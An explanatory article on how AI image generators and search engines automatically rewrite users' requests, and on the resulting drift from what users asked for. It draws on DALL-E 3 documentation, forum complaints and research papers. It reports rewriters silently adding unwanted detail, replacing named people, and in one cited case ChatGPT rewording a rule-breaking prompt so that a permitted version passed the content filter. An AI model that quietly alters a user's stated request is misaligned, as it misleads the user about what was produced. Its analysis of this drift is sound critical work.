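# Automatic prompt rewriting by AI systems and drift from what the user asked for

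## What automatic prompt rewriting is and what counts as drift

Automatic prompt rewriting is the practice of altering a user's instruction to an AI system before the system carries it out. The instruction, or prompt, is ordinary text, such as a request for a picture, a video, an answer or a piece of code. In the simplest arrangement, the prompt goes straight to the model that produces the result, called the *generator*. Many products first send the user's text (the *original prompt*) to a *rewriter*, a model or program that writes a new version (the *rewritten prompt*) and passes it to the generator. The rewriter is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its version is usually longer than the user's.

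DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI built and Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service until March 2026, is a well-documented case of automatic prompt rewriting. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt transformation*, a language model first revised the prompt to improve quality and add safety guidance. A content filter then checked the prompt and, where applicable, the output. If the filter blocked the request, the user got a notice naming the category and severity of the problem. The revision applied to every request, and customers could not switch it off.

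People who use an image-generation app may not see how their prompt was rewritten. Azure included the rewritten prompt in the data it returned to the developer's program, but the app's users could read it only if the developer chose to display it. Other systems do not return the rewritten prompt. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image generators and was able to record the rewritten prompts from Ideogram, but not those from OpenAI's GPT-Image or Google's Nano Banana, which rewrote prompts internally without revealing the result. The other five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they received the original prompt unchanged.

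A user who finds an unrequested mountain in the background of a picture cannot tell whether the rewriting model or the image generator added it. Image generators normally produce a different picture on each run, and Microsoft warns that the rewriting also varies from run to run.

### Four operations that share the name

The mildest kind of rewriting is paraphrase, which puts the same request in other words. *Prompt expansion* adds details or requirements that the original prompt did not state. *PromptSMC* (2026), an image-generation method, gives a language model separate instructions for the two. The instruction for minimal rewrites is to "Rephrase without changing meaning or adding details," while the one for extensive rewrites asks for a prompt "more detailed and descriptive while keeping the original intent." Another instruction allows changes only to wording and photographic presentation,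 and forbids any change to the identity, number, colour or position of objects.

Even a paraphrase can slightly change the image, because image generators are sensitive to wording. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) trains an image model on corrected prompts and separates the effect of the correction from the effect of restating the whole scene in new words. It calls the second effect "rewrite drift" and aims to remove it.

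A *prompt optimizer* searches for, or is trained to write, prompts that score higher on a chosen measure, called the *reward*. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes one that searches, called RATTPO. In the first round, a language model writes eight paraphrases of the original prompt. The generator makes images from each, and a separate program scores the images. The language model then compares the best and worst prompts so far, proposes four hypotheses about what the score favours (one might be that it favours prompts that specify the lighting), and writes eight new prompts based on them. After 20 rounds, the system returns the best-scoring of the 160 prompts. The user sees none of these steps, and the system selects prompts by score, which may not match what the user wanted.

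The remaining kind of rewriting is editing for policy or safety. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* reports that in 2022 Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence that DALL-E 2 added words such as "black" or "woman" to prompts like "doctor" so that the results would not all show white men. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reports that ChatGPT could reword a prompt that broke the content rules, apparently by accident, so that a permitted version went through.

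A single rewriting step can do several of these things at once. According to Microsoft's page, the enrichment and the safety guidance both come from one instruction, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a new phrase in a rewritten prompt was added for appearance or for policy.

### Intent, stated and unstated

Nearly all of these rewriters come with a promise to preserve what the user meant. Microsoft's page includes the phrase "while maintaining intent", and the DALL-E 3 rewriting rules reported in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* require that the original prompt's intent be maintained. Checking such a promise requires knowing what "intent" means, and the word covers two things.

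*Stated intent* is what the original prompt explicitly asks for, and *unstated intent* is what the user wants but did not write down. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) formalizes this distinction and presents a system that asks users questions before generating an image. The paper represents a user's true intent as a desired value for each visual feature of the image. The system starts with values only for the features the user mentioned, and each answer fills in another.

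A prompt is *underspecified* when it leaves important values open, so that many different outputs would satisfy it but the user would not accept all of them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define the term similarly for language-model applications, as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt" that leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language. People are not being careless when they leave out what they expect the listener to supply.

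*Intent drift* occurs when rewriting makes the prompt or its output depart from the user's stated or unstated intent. Some 2026 papers, including Zhang, Cao and colleagues' *When Users Change Their Minds* and Liu, Lin and colleagues' *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, use the same term for a different problem, in which users change what they want during a conversation. Drift takes three forms: the rewriter drops a stated element (*omission*), changes one (*contradiction*), or adds something unstated that the user does not want (*addition*).

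Users reported all three in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One complained that revised prompts often removed specific details. Another asked for the OpenAI logo on a green background, but the rewriter changed this to an emblem of "openness and artificial intelligence", and the user got a green coin bearing a dollar sign. That is a contradiction, and possibly also a policy edit, since the logo is a trademark. *Maestro* (2025) describes a system that improves images by repeatedly editing the prompt, and reports another source of contradiction. A language model given a fantastical prompt may flag the scene as illogical and propose a "fix" that departs from what the user asked for. Each edit builds on the last, so the error can compound.

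Omitting part of a prompt is sometimes right, though omission looks like the clearest fault of the three. Huang and colleagues studied prompts that mention a thing without asking to see it, such as "The coach is as fierce as a tiger," for which an image generator put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Prompt expansion reduced such errors somewhat, mostly because the rewriter had dropped the unwanted thing from the text. A checker that counts missing words would mark that omission as drift, although the user would presumably consider it a correction.

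### The sunflower and the bees

The forum thread began with a simpler case, in which a developer sent DALL-E 3 the prompt "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" and got back an image and a five-sentence revised prompt. The rewriter kept every element the developer had stated and added a scene around them.

| Element | What the rewriter did | Is it drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Acrylic painting | Kept, and sharpened to "intricately detailed" and "vibrant" | The medium is intact. The added intricacy is drift for this user, who wanted less |
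| A sunflower | Kept, and sharpened: towering, in full bloom, golden petals, mottled seeds | Mostly not; this is close to what the word already suggests |
| Bees | Kept, and sharpened: they surround the flower, some in the air, some on it | Unclear. "With bees" fits two bees as well as a swarm |
| Pollen on the bees, nectar-gathering | New | Compatible with the request, but more detail to paint |
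| Blue sky | New | Unclear. Something has to be behind the flower, though it could be bare canvas |
| Wispy clouds | New | Probably, given the complaint |
| A serene mood | New | Unclear; the user said nothing about mood |

The right-hand column is based on the developer's later explanation and would otherwise be guesswork. The developer wrote that the image was beautiful, "but too much." They wanted a less complex picture and compared the task to photography, where one removes things to get a stronger image. The rewrite neither omitted nor contradicted anything in the stated intent. The drift consists entirely of additions, and recognizing it requires knowing about a wish that the developer had not included in the prompt. It is also spread across the additions, so no single item in the table is objectionable. Even "intricately detailed", the phrase that most plainly goes against the developer's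 wish, describes an element the rewriter kept.

The developer, however, stated the wish for simplicity only after seeing the image. We can't tell from the thread whether they had wanted simplicity all along or only after seeing the crowded picture, and the same is true of most complaints of this type.

The developer later tried again, with a preface claiming that the prompt already had full detail. The rewriter expanded it anyway, this time describing a few small, striped bees, green leaves around the bloom and a plain sky-blue backdrop, with no clouds or pollen. Two samples are not many, but most of the additions seem to describe just one of many plausible sunflower scenes, since they changed while the request for a sunflower with bees stayed the same.

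### Why additions are hard to judge

Microsoft illustrates prompt rewriting with the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline." The rewritten version adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, parks, Puget Sound and snow-covered Mount Rainier. Not all of this is drift, because the generator cannot paint a skyline without some buildings, light and sky. Microsoft's comparison image, made without rewriting, is simpler and has minimal detail, but it also includes things the prompt didn't specify. Someone who asks for Seattle will most likely be glad of the Space Needle, and the generator might have included it anyway. The sunset is riskier, because a user who wanted a grey morning would have to notice it and then find out where it came from.

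So the gaps get filled with or without a rewriter, and what matters is who fills them and whether the user would accept the result. Yang and colleagues measured how reliably language models fill them on their own. They collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice, writing product descriptions), left some out of each prompt, and checked whether the output still met them. In 41.1% of cases, the model satisfied the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. As one would expect, gaps with a conventional answer are safer to leave to the model than gaps that depend on the particular case.

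Huang and colleagues used a control that would help with the Space Needle example. To learn whether a generator drew an object because the prompt mentioned it, they replaced the word with a blank and counted how often the object still appeared. A similar check for a rewriter would be to run the original prompt many times, count how often the generator produces the detail the rewriter added, and attribute to the rewriter only the increase above that rate.

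Automated tests of drift mostly avoid the problem by defining drift to exclude compatible added detail. They rely on a *judge model*, a language or vision model that scores outputs or detects drift in place of human raters, and what counts as drift depends on its instructions. The judge in *PE-OPSD* (2026), which filters rewritten prompts before they become training data, rejects any that lose or alter a stated fact, but accepts new lighting, style and background that contradict nothing. Kim and colleagues went further, instructing their judge not to count compatible added detail as drift and to ignore "possible unspecified intent." They report a drift rate of 0.0% in every category for their method, although one of its optimized prompts turns "A car drives on a road" into a cream-coloured classic car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages.

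That figure is informative because the judge does catch omissions and contradictions. On 64 harder prompts, it found a dropped or contradicted object in 37.5% of the rewrites from PAG, an older trained rewriter. However, it compares only the two texts, not the images, and the figure would not reflect that a user had a rainy motorway in mind. The sunflower prompt would also pass. The Boogu Team's *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open-source image model, presents a different ideal in its section on rewriting, titled "A Translator, Not an Enhancer." The developer who typed the sunflower prompt would probably have agreed, but another user who typed the same seven words might have been delighted with the clouds.

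For that reason, a test of rewriting needs a *verbatim condition* for comparison, in which the system passes on the original prompt unchanged, or as nearly unchanged as the system allows. DALL-E 3 needed extra instructions to do this. In the forum thread, an OpenAI employee explained that the model expects detailed prompts because of how OpenAI trained it, and suggested a preface that claims a need to test very simple prompts and ends "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS." The sunflower developer reported that it worked, and an older Microsoft page, *What is prompt transformation?*, recommended the same wording. Other users got mixed results with their own prefaces, so an experimenter would have to read the returned prompt each time to check that it hadn't changed. A study can then test whether the rewritten prompt gives this user more of what they wanted than the verbatim prompt does.

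## When a rewriter can help in theory and when it must guess

Researchers who build prompt optimizers write their aim as a formula, and the formula shows where a rewriter can part ways with the user. Kim and colleagues, who built the optimizer RATTPO, state it like this:

*p*\* = arg max over *p* in *M*(*p*₀) of E[ *R*( *G*(*p*, ε), *p*₀ ) ]

Here *p*₀ is the original prompt and *p* is a candidate rewrite. *G* is the generator, which turns a prompt and random noise, ε, into an image. *R* is the reward, which depends on both the image and the original prompt. Because the image varies with the noise, E averages the reward over the noise, and RATTPO estimates this average from ten images per prompt. *M*(*p*₀) is the set of prompts that preserve the meaning of *p*₀, and "arg max" picks the prompt in that set with the highest average reward.

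The reward compares the image with the user's text, *p*₀, and not with the rewritten prompt, *p*. Suppose a user asks for five apples and the generator counts badly. A rewriter could shorten the prompt to "apples", and every image would then match the rewritten prompt. But an image with seven apples would still lose points when scored against *p*₀. *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhan, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same safeguard for a trained rewriter and treats the rewritten prompt only as an intermediate step. Its formula has no *M*(*p*₀), so only the score holds the rewriter to the user's meaning.

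The safeguard covers only what the user wrote. If *p*₀ is "A car drives on a road", comparing the image with *p*₀ cannot show which kind of road is better, so any preference must come from another part of *R*.

A loose *M*(*p*₀) can therefore allow drift. RATTPO defines this set only by instructing the language model to preserve the original meaning, and no step in the search rejects prompts that don't. RATTPO also instructs the model to identify aspects of the image that the original prompt leaves unspecified and to vary the details it supplies for them. The reward then selects among the variants, so much of the search is over details the user didn't specify.

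Drift can also enter through a reward that differs from the user's own. One of the four rewards in the RATTPO experiments asks a vision-language model to grade each image partly on "creativity beyond a literal interpretation", so a literal image can score lower even when the user wanted one. Another reward comes from a model trained on many people's preferences. The formula averages over noise, not over users, so choosing one *R* for everybody also means choosing whose taste to optimize for. When Kim and colleagues optimized prompts for one person's modelled taste, the gain by the modelled tastes of nine other people was about a tenth as large.

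### Translating a request and filling its gaps

A rewriter can raise the reward by translating the request into wording that the generator handles better. This requires knowledge of the generator but not of the user. Zhan and colleagues explain that image models learn from captioned pictures on the web, and that the best pictures tend to have professional captions with artists' names and photographic terms. The models therefore respond well to prompts in that style, which most people cannot write. *Boogu-Image-0.1* gives a smaller example with two Chinese prompts for a paper-cut dragon and phoenix, one of which adds the character for "and". The added character breaks up a four-character idiom that the model had learned as a unit, so the image changes markedly although the meaning does not. A rewriter that has learned which version works better can use it without asking the user.

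A rewriter can also help by doing some of the reasoning a prompt requires before the generator draws the image. The Boogu Team's rewriter works out "the result of 7 × 8" and "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk". The second requires a small guess, because both platypuses and echidnas fit the description.

Users seem to be bad at rewording their own prompts. Zhan and colleagues took DiffusionDB, a log of 1.8 million interactions with an image generator, and grouped it into about 30,000 sessions in which one person kept revising a similar prompt. They used two automatic scoring models to compare images from the first and last prompt of each session, and found little improvement on average. They attribute this to the lack of words in an image that users could borrow for their next attempt, as they can from a page of search results. The result suggests that a rewriter could help, but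 it is more about users' skill with wording than their satisfaction, because the scoring models could not detect whether an image had moved closer to what the user privately wanted.

The other way a rewriter can help is by filling gaps, using the original prompt, general knowledge of what people tend to want, and whatever history the system gives it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* illustrates the benefits of rewriting with the request "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster". The rewritten prompt specifies an underlined title, a dark navy chalkboard background, three vertical sections, drawings of a book, a shopping cart and a rocket, and a footer. The request implies the three laws but not the navy background, which a teacher who planned to print the poster on a school printer might regret. The Boogu Team argues that the generator would otherwise have settled such matters arbitrarily. That is fair, but the rewriter's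 choice is still a guess, even if a better-organized one.

A rewriter can use the same words both to translate a prompt for the generator and to guess what the user wants. An artist's name may improve the rendering and also impose a style. Giving each of five apples a position helps the generator draw the right number, but it also fixes an arrangement the user never mentioned. A workable test is to count a change as translation if everyone who might have typed the original prompt would accept it, and as a guess if some would object.

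### What a guess is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Many users send an app the same short prompt, and the image from the unexpanded prompt satisfies each of them at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rewriter could add a detail. Users who wanted that detail would be satisfied at 1.0, and the rest at 0.2. If the guess is right for a share *q* of users, average satisfaction is

1.0 × *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.8*q*

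This exceeds 0.6 only when *q* is greater than one half. The app could also ask each user, which yields 1.0 minus a penalty for the time and annoyance of the question.

| Guess is right for | Average satisfaction | Users worse off than without expansion | Asking is best if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.52 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 40% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 20% | 0.16 |
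| 90% | 0.92 | 10% | 0.08 |

(In the top row the app does better to leave the prompt alone than to guess, so asking has to beat 0.6.)

When the rewriter guesses right for 60% of users, the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.68, so a developer who judges by the average will ship it, even though scores for the other 40% drop from 0.6 to 0.2. Asking users what they want is better than guessing if the question lowers the score by less than 0.32 and users can answer it. The developer with the sunflower prompt might not have been able to answer before seeing a picture.

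The break-even point of one half comes from the invented numbers. In general, expanding the prompt helps only if the guess is right more often than (unexpanded − wrong) / (right − wrong). If satisfaction after a wrong guess is 0.5, the rewriter breaks even by guessing right for one user in five. If the short prompt alone gives everyone a satisfaction of 0.8, it must guess right for three in four. Gap-filling therefore becomes less useful as generators get better at handling short prompts, even if the rewriter doesn't change.

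How often a guess can be right depends on how much users agree. If they are evenly split among three settings for a picture, no single guess suits more than a third of them, however capable the language model. The risk also grows with the number of details added. Suppose each detail suits 90% of users, independently of the others, and one unwanted detail spoils the picture. Six additions then suit 53% of users, and seven suit 48%. That assumption is harsh, since most people accept a small unwanted detail, but it shows how a rewrite can fail many users even when each added detail is a reasonable guess.

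### A rewriter that "can only help and never hurt"

In *Boogu-Image-0.1*, the Boogu Team criticizes rewriters that expand every prompt. The team argues that a well-designed rewriter is "lower-bounded by the identity transformation", meaning that it never does worse than passing the prompt on unchanged. If a prompt is already clear, well specified and free of conflicts, the rewriter leaves it essentially as it is. Under this principle, the team claims, "rewriting can only help and never hurt."

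If a rewriter could compare the image from the original prompt with the image from a rewritten one, and pick the better by the user's own standard, the user would never get a worse image than the original prompt gives. But the rewriter has to choose before the user has seen either image, so it must estimate which one the user would prefer. The guarantee then holds only if the rewriter leaves alone every prompt for which rewriting would produce a worse image for that particular user.

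The Boogu rule addresses only the first of these conditions. In the invented example, every user sent the same underspecified prompt, so a rewriter that follows the rule perfectly expands it for all of them and leaves 40% worse off. To keep the promise, the rewriter would also have to leave the prompt unchanged, or ask the user, when the prompt is vague and the guess is risky. Even whether a prompt is clear depends on the user. "Acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" is a complete specification for someone who wants a sunflower, some bees and bare canvas.

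RATTPO does not guarantee a result that scores at least as well as the original prompt, even by its own reward, because the original is not among the candidates it scores. OPT2I, an earlier optimizer that Kim and colleagues use as a baseline, does include it. Adding the original to RATTPO would use one of its 160 tries, but would only guarantee that the measured score doesn't fall, not that the user is satisfied.

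As evidence, *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports an "advantage score" from side-by-side comparisons of images made with and without the rewriter:

(wins + ties) / (losses + ties)

A score above 1 means that wins outnumber losses, which is much weaker than "never hurt". For example, a hypothetical 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties give a score of 65/55, or about 1.18, even though rewriting made things worse in 35 cases out of 100. The Boogu Team found that larger reasoning models generally scored higher as rewriters, though one with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion. On unsafe prompts the score fell below 1, because the rewriter is designed to sanitize them. That may be good policy, but it makes the results worse by the user's standard.

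The report also tests its models with and without "Thinking", the setting in which a reasoning model rewrites the prompt first. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Bench, English prompts: overall (Base model) | 51.00 | 53.73 |
| Qwen-Image-Bench, English prompts: creativity | 47.52 | 56.24 |
| GenEval: overall (Turbo model) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
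| GenEval: attributes | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GenEval: position | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| DPG-Bench: overall (Turbo model) | 88.35 | 87.23 |
| ImgEdit-Bench: overall (Edit model) | 4.51 | 4.64 |
| ImgEdit-Bench: extracting an object | 3.69 | 4.32 |
| ImgEdit-Bench: adding an object | 4.71 | 4.59 |

The drop in the position score is a problem because where an object should stand is part of the user's stated intent, and putting it somewhere else is clearly an error. The overall GenEval score doesn't show this drop because gains on attributes, colours and counting offset it. The Boogu Team warns that GenEval and DPG-Bench track human preference poorly, and has a point, since the generator that people rank highest of six recent ones scores mid-table on both. The drop in position therefore doesn't show that users would like the rewritten images less overall, but it does count against "never".

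Rewriting did better in the human votes. In more than 4,000 blind comparisons among nine models, the Turbo model with rewriting clearly beat the same model without it at rendering text. However, a vision-language model wrote the 1,200 prompts, imitating 27 kinds of user. The voters had not written the prompts or had a picture in mind beforehand, so their votes could not show whether an image departed from what a user wanted but had not stated.

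### Query drift in search engines

Search engines faced the same problem decades earlier. *Query expansion* adds related words to a search before running it. The classic version is pseudo-relevance feedback (PRF), in which the engine runs the user's query, treats the top results as relevant, takes characteristic words from them and searches again. *Explaining When PRF Fails* (Liang, McDonald and Ounis, 2026) describes *query drift* as what happens when irrelevant added words pull the results away from what the user meant. As with hidden prompt rewriting, the searcher gets no notice that the engine changed the query.

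Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft write in *A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion* that, over a large set of queries, expansion helps nearly as many as it hurts. A good method helps slightly more than it hurts, so expanding every query is often the best simple way to raise the average, even though it makes some searches much worse. They measured each query's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. In one standard set of 50 queries, TREC 6, expansion raised the score by more than 0.05 for 14 queries and lowered it by more than 0.05 for 13. In another, TREC 8, it raised the score by that much for 18 queries and lowered it for 7. "Tourists, violence" scored higher with related words added. "Lyme disease" and "supercritical fluids" scored lower because the relevant documents used exactly those technical terms, so searching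 for the user's words verbatim worked better.

They then tried to build a search-engine version of the Boogu principle, a system that falls back on the original query when expansion goes wrong. Their best detector runs both searches and checks whether the important words in the original results become much rarer in the expanded results. If so, the user gets the original results. Because the test sets include relevance judgments, they could also compute a "perfect choice" score, the average if the system always picked the better of the two lists.

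| Query set | Always expand | Automatic fallback | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 6 | 0.2013 | 0.2197 | 0.2468 |
| TREC 7 | 0.2524 | 0.2394 | 0.2711 |
| TREC 8 | 0.2715 | 0.2812 | 0.3011 |

The perfect-choice column shows what a true lower bound would deliver. The detector captured about 40% of the available gain on TREC 6 and a third on TREC 8, but on TREC 7 it did worse than expanding every query. It flagged only 3 of the 13 queries that expansion badly hurt on TREC 6. It missed "Legionnaires' disease" on TREC 8 because the expanded search returned documents about soldiers and veterans that also mentioned disease, so the important words were still there. The detector also had an advantage over a prompt rewriter that decides in advance, since it could inspect both sets of results first.

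Those figures come from older search methods and from relevance judgments. Liang and colleagues more recently tested expansion with people, using a neural search engine and 43 queries. They mixed documents from the expanded and unexpanded results in one grid, hid which was which, and recorded what participants selected as relevant. Expansion helped 9 queries (20.9%) and harmed 11 (25.6%), with no clear preference for the other 23. In a second round with new participants, turning expansion off for the harmed queries raised engagement by 68.5%, while applying it only to the queries it helped raised engagement by 37.0%. The invented example assumed that a wrong guess hurts as much as a right one helps, but this result suggests that in search a wrong guess hurts more. However, the set of queries was small, and the participants were judging results for queries someone else had written.

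Average performance was such a poor guide that researchers changed how they evaluated systems. *Estimating Robust Query Models with Convex Optimization* (Collins-Thompson) describes query expansion algorithms as often better on average but "highly unstable", and proposes a method that reduces the number and size of the failures while keeping most of the gains. *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) describes a shared evaluation whose risk-sensitive task tested systems against several baselines, including one that a team could supply itself.

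Large language models have not removed the problem. Abe, Kato and Takeoka (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, found that expansion by these models can significantly worsen search when the model lacks knowledge of the subject and adds wrong terms, or when the query is ambiguous and the model narrows the results to one reading. The second failure is gap-filling, and a model with more knowledge would not necessarily avoid it, because the missing fact is about the searcher. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) reports drift when a model writes a hypothetical document to search with, partly because the document can contain invented content. Giving less weight to rewrites that retrieved irrelevant documents increased the share of relevant documents among the top 100 by up to 14.52% on one test set.

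Rewriting a search query is only partly comparable to rewriting an image prompt. A search engine can include results for the original query alongside those for the rewrite, as the grid in Liang and colleagues' study did, and a searcher can skip a bad result. A single generated image shows only one version of the sky. Search researchers can also check rewrites against relevance judgments, while an image request usually comes with no record of what the user would have accepted.

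## What developers' documents say their systems add

OpenAI's main explanation for rewriting DALL-E 3 prompts starts with the captions the model learned from. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues point out that captions from the web usually name the main subject but leave out the background, the number of objects, and their colours and positions. Some don't describe the picture at all, such as "is he finished...just about!" for a photo of a quilt under an iron.

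OpenAI trained a separate model to write long captions covering the background, style, colours and any visible text, and used it to recaption the training images. It then trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% ordinary ones. The ordinary captions were meant to keep DALL-E 3 from depending on the captioning model's habits, such as ending every caption with a full stop.

Generators tend to do badly with text unlike their training data, so the team concluded that its models would work best if given only long, detailed prompts. Because most users type short prompts, the team used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to expand them, and called this step "upsampling".

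Short prompts still worked, though. In a preliminary experiment, an automatic measure compared generated images with captions. A generator trained mostly on long captions scored slightly better than one trained on ordinary captions when the measure used ordinary captions, and much better when it used long ones. The training therefore explains why OpenAI expanded prompts by default, but not why developers could not opt out.

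### What OpenAI told GPT-4 to write

Betker and colleagues' paper includes the instruction they gave GPT-4. It described users as people who want "detailed, amazing images" and told GPT-4 to make their short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive", in 15 to 80 words. None of its five rules required GPT-4 to keep the user's meaning, although the ChatGPT rules reported by The Decoder did.

The sample answers in the instruction go well beyond the requests. For "a man holding a sword", the answer describes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, raising a sword that glows blue. For a frog playing dominoes, the answer adds an elderly raccoon as the opponent, a green tablecloth, a forest, and a jacket and jeans for the frog. The raccoon is a reasonable guess because dominoes usually takes two players, but the jeans are only decorative.

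In another example, GPT-4 both translated and guessed when it rewrote a badly misspelled request for a small vessel propelled on water by oars, sails or an engine. It corrected the spelling, which anyone who had typed the prompt would accept. It also guessed at a scene, putting the boat on a serene lake in warm sunlight with birds overhead, and some users would not accept that addition.

The team tested the effect on DrawBench, a set of prompts that stress-test image generators. A judge model marked each image as correct or incorrect:

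| Generator | Correct with original prompts | Correct with prompts expanded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

The judge compared every image with the original prompt, not the expanded one. DALL-E 3 improved by 10.6 percentage points and the other two by 3.4 and 4.2. That fits the explanation about training captions, although DALL-E 3 differed from the others in many other ways. But OpenAI told the judge to ignore objects that the prompt did not mention, so adding unwanted objects would not lower an image's score. OpenAI also found that the judge did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, particularly those that involved counting.

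Human raters also compared DALL-E 3 with its competitors, but when they judged how well an image followed the prompt, they saw the expanded caption instead of the original. A generator could therefore score very well on that test while drawing a scene the user would not recognize as what they asked for.

### Edits for policy

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 turned ChatGPT users' requests into the prompts that DALL-E 3 received, and OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to answer vague requests by "filling in interesting details to generate a more compelling image." To enforce content rules, GPT-4 also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and gave people specific attributes. The system refused requests for a living artist's style instead of rewriting them, and OpenAI also kept a list of blocked names.

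Removing names is deliberate. A test prompt for LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player as a jockey", and one for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader". Users whose prompts are refused at least know that they didn't get what they asked for, but users whose prompts are changed this way get a picture of somebody else and may blame the generator for a bad likeness unless they can read the rewritten prompt.

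An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew public figures even after their names had been replaced with generic wording, so OpenAI added refusals, more blocked names and a filter on finished images. OpenAI then tested the launch version on 500 prompts from its early trial that it had found likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image-generation component refused 29.0%. Another 0.7% still produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced images without one. OpenAI does not report how many prompts in that last group had asked for a particular person, so the figures don't show how often the system left out someone the user had requested.

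The rewriter also filled in what people looked like. In the early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions when a prompt did not specify appearance. For a prompt such as "A portrait of a veterinarian", the person's appearance was then shaped by OpenAI's deliberate tuning instead of the generator's skewed defaults. OpenAI concedes that the result may not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture".

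In the system card, OpenAI writes that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt", carry biases of its own and conflict with individual users' preferences. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. In one example, a picture of tiny potato kings at a palace of golden potatoes also included a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles.

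Adding one word to a prompt can change parts of the image that the word doesn't describe. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, both the man and the blurred scenery behind him changed.

### Reading the rewrite and asking for less

Developers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) could see the rewritten prompt in a field called `revised_prompt`, returned with the image. OpenAI's guide for these developers, *What’s new with DALL·E-3?*, confirms that they, like Azure's customers, could not disable the rewriting. Its example prompt is "An infinite, uniform grid of tessellated cubes." The rewrite adds an isometric perspective and consistent light. It also adds two conflicting media, describing the cubes as "painted carefully" and ending by calling the picture "a digitally rendered image", though the original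 prompt did not mention a medium.

A separate setting controlled the style of the image. Its default, "vivid", leaned towards "hyper-real and dramatic images", and OpenAI recommended the alternative, "natural", for subjects that DALL-E 3 exaggerated. If an image looked overdone, either the rewritten prompt or the style setting could therefore be the cause.

OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, also told developers how to ask for less rewriting. It recommended the same "use it AS-IS" preface that an OpenAI employee suggested for the sunflower prompt. For prompts that already ran to several sentences, the employee suggested the milder "My prompt has full detail so no need to add more" in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*. Both are requests to GPT-4, which does the rewriting, rather than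 settings, so they work only if GPT-4 follows them.

### OpenAI's current image models

OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 in May 2026. Developers can use its successors, the GPT Image models, in two ways, and the documentation for these differs on prompt rewriting.

One way to generate an image is to ask a chat model, such as GPT-6 Astra, which calls the image generator as a tool. OpenAI says the chat model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance" and returns the result in `revised_prompt`. The tool's listed options cover size, quality, file format, compression, background, and whether to create or edit an image, but none turns off the revision.

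OpenAI's example on this page starts from a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt reads in part, "Both animals are cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style." It also specifies that the otter wears the scarf, which is a good guess at the meaning of an ambiguous phrase that many generators would have trouble with. The cuteness is also a guess, but it adds something the request didn't mention. Most people who ask for a cat hugging an otter probably want it, but it would spoil a deadpan illustration or a plate for a field guide. The example is still far more restrained than the frog in jeans.

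The second way is to call the image model directly, which OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends for making a single image from one prompt. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for this route, describes `revised_prompt` as a field for models that support prompt revision and says it is "Not returned by GPT image models." That could mean that nothing revises the prompt, or that something does and developers can't see the revised version.

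Microsoft tells customers of its own service that prompt transformation isn't available for a model that doesn't return the revised-prompt field. Huang and colleagues, however, counted GPT-Image among the systems that rewrite prompts internally. Researchers who want their prompts used verbatim would probably do best to call the image model directly, which at least avoids the chat model's documented revision. But they can't confirm that the prompt arrived unchanged, because the models that replaced DALL-E 3 don't return the prompt text as it did.

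### Google's switch and its 30-word limit

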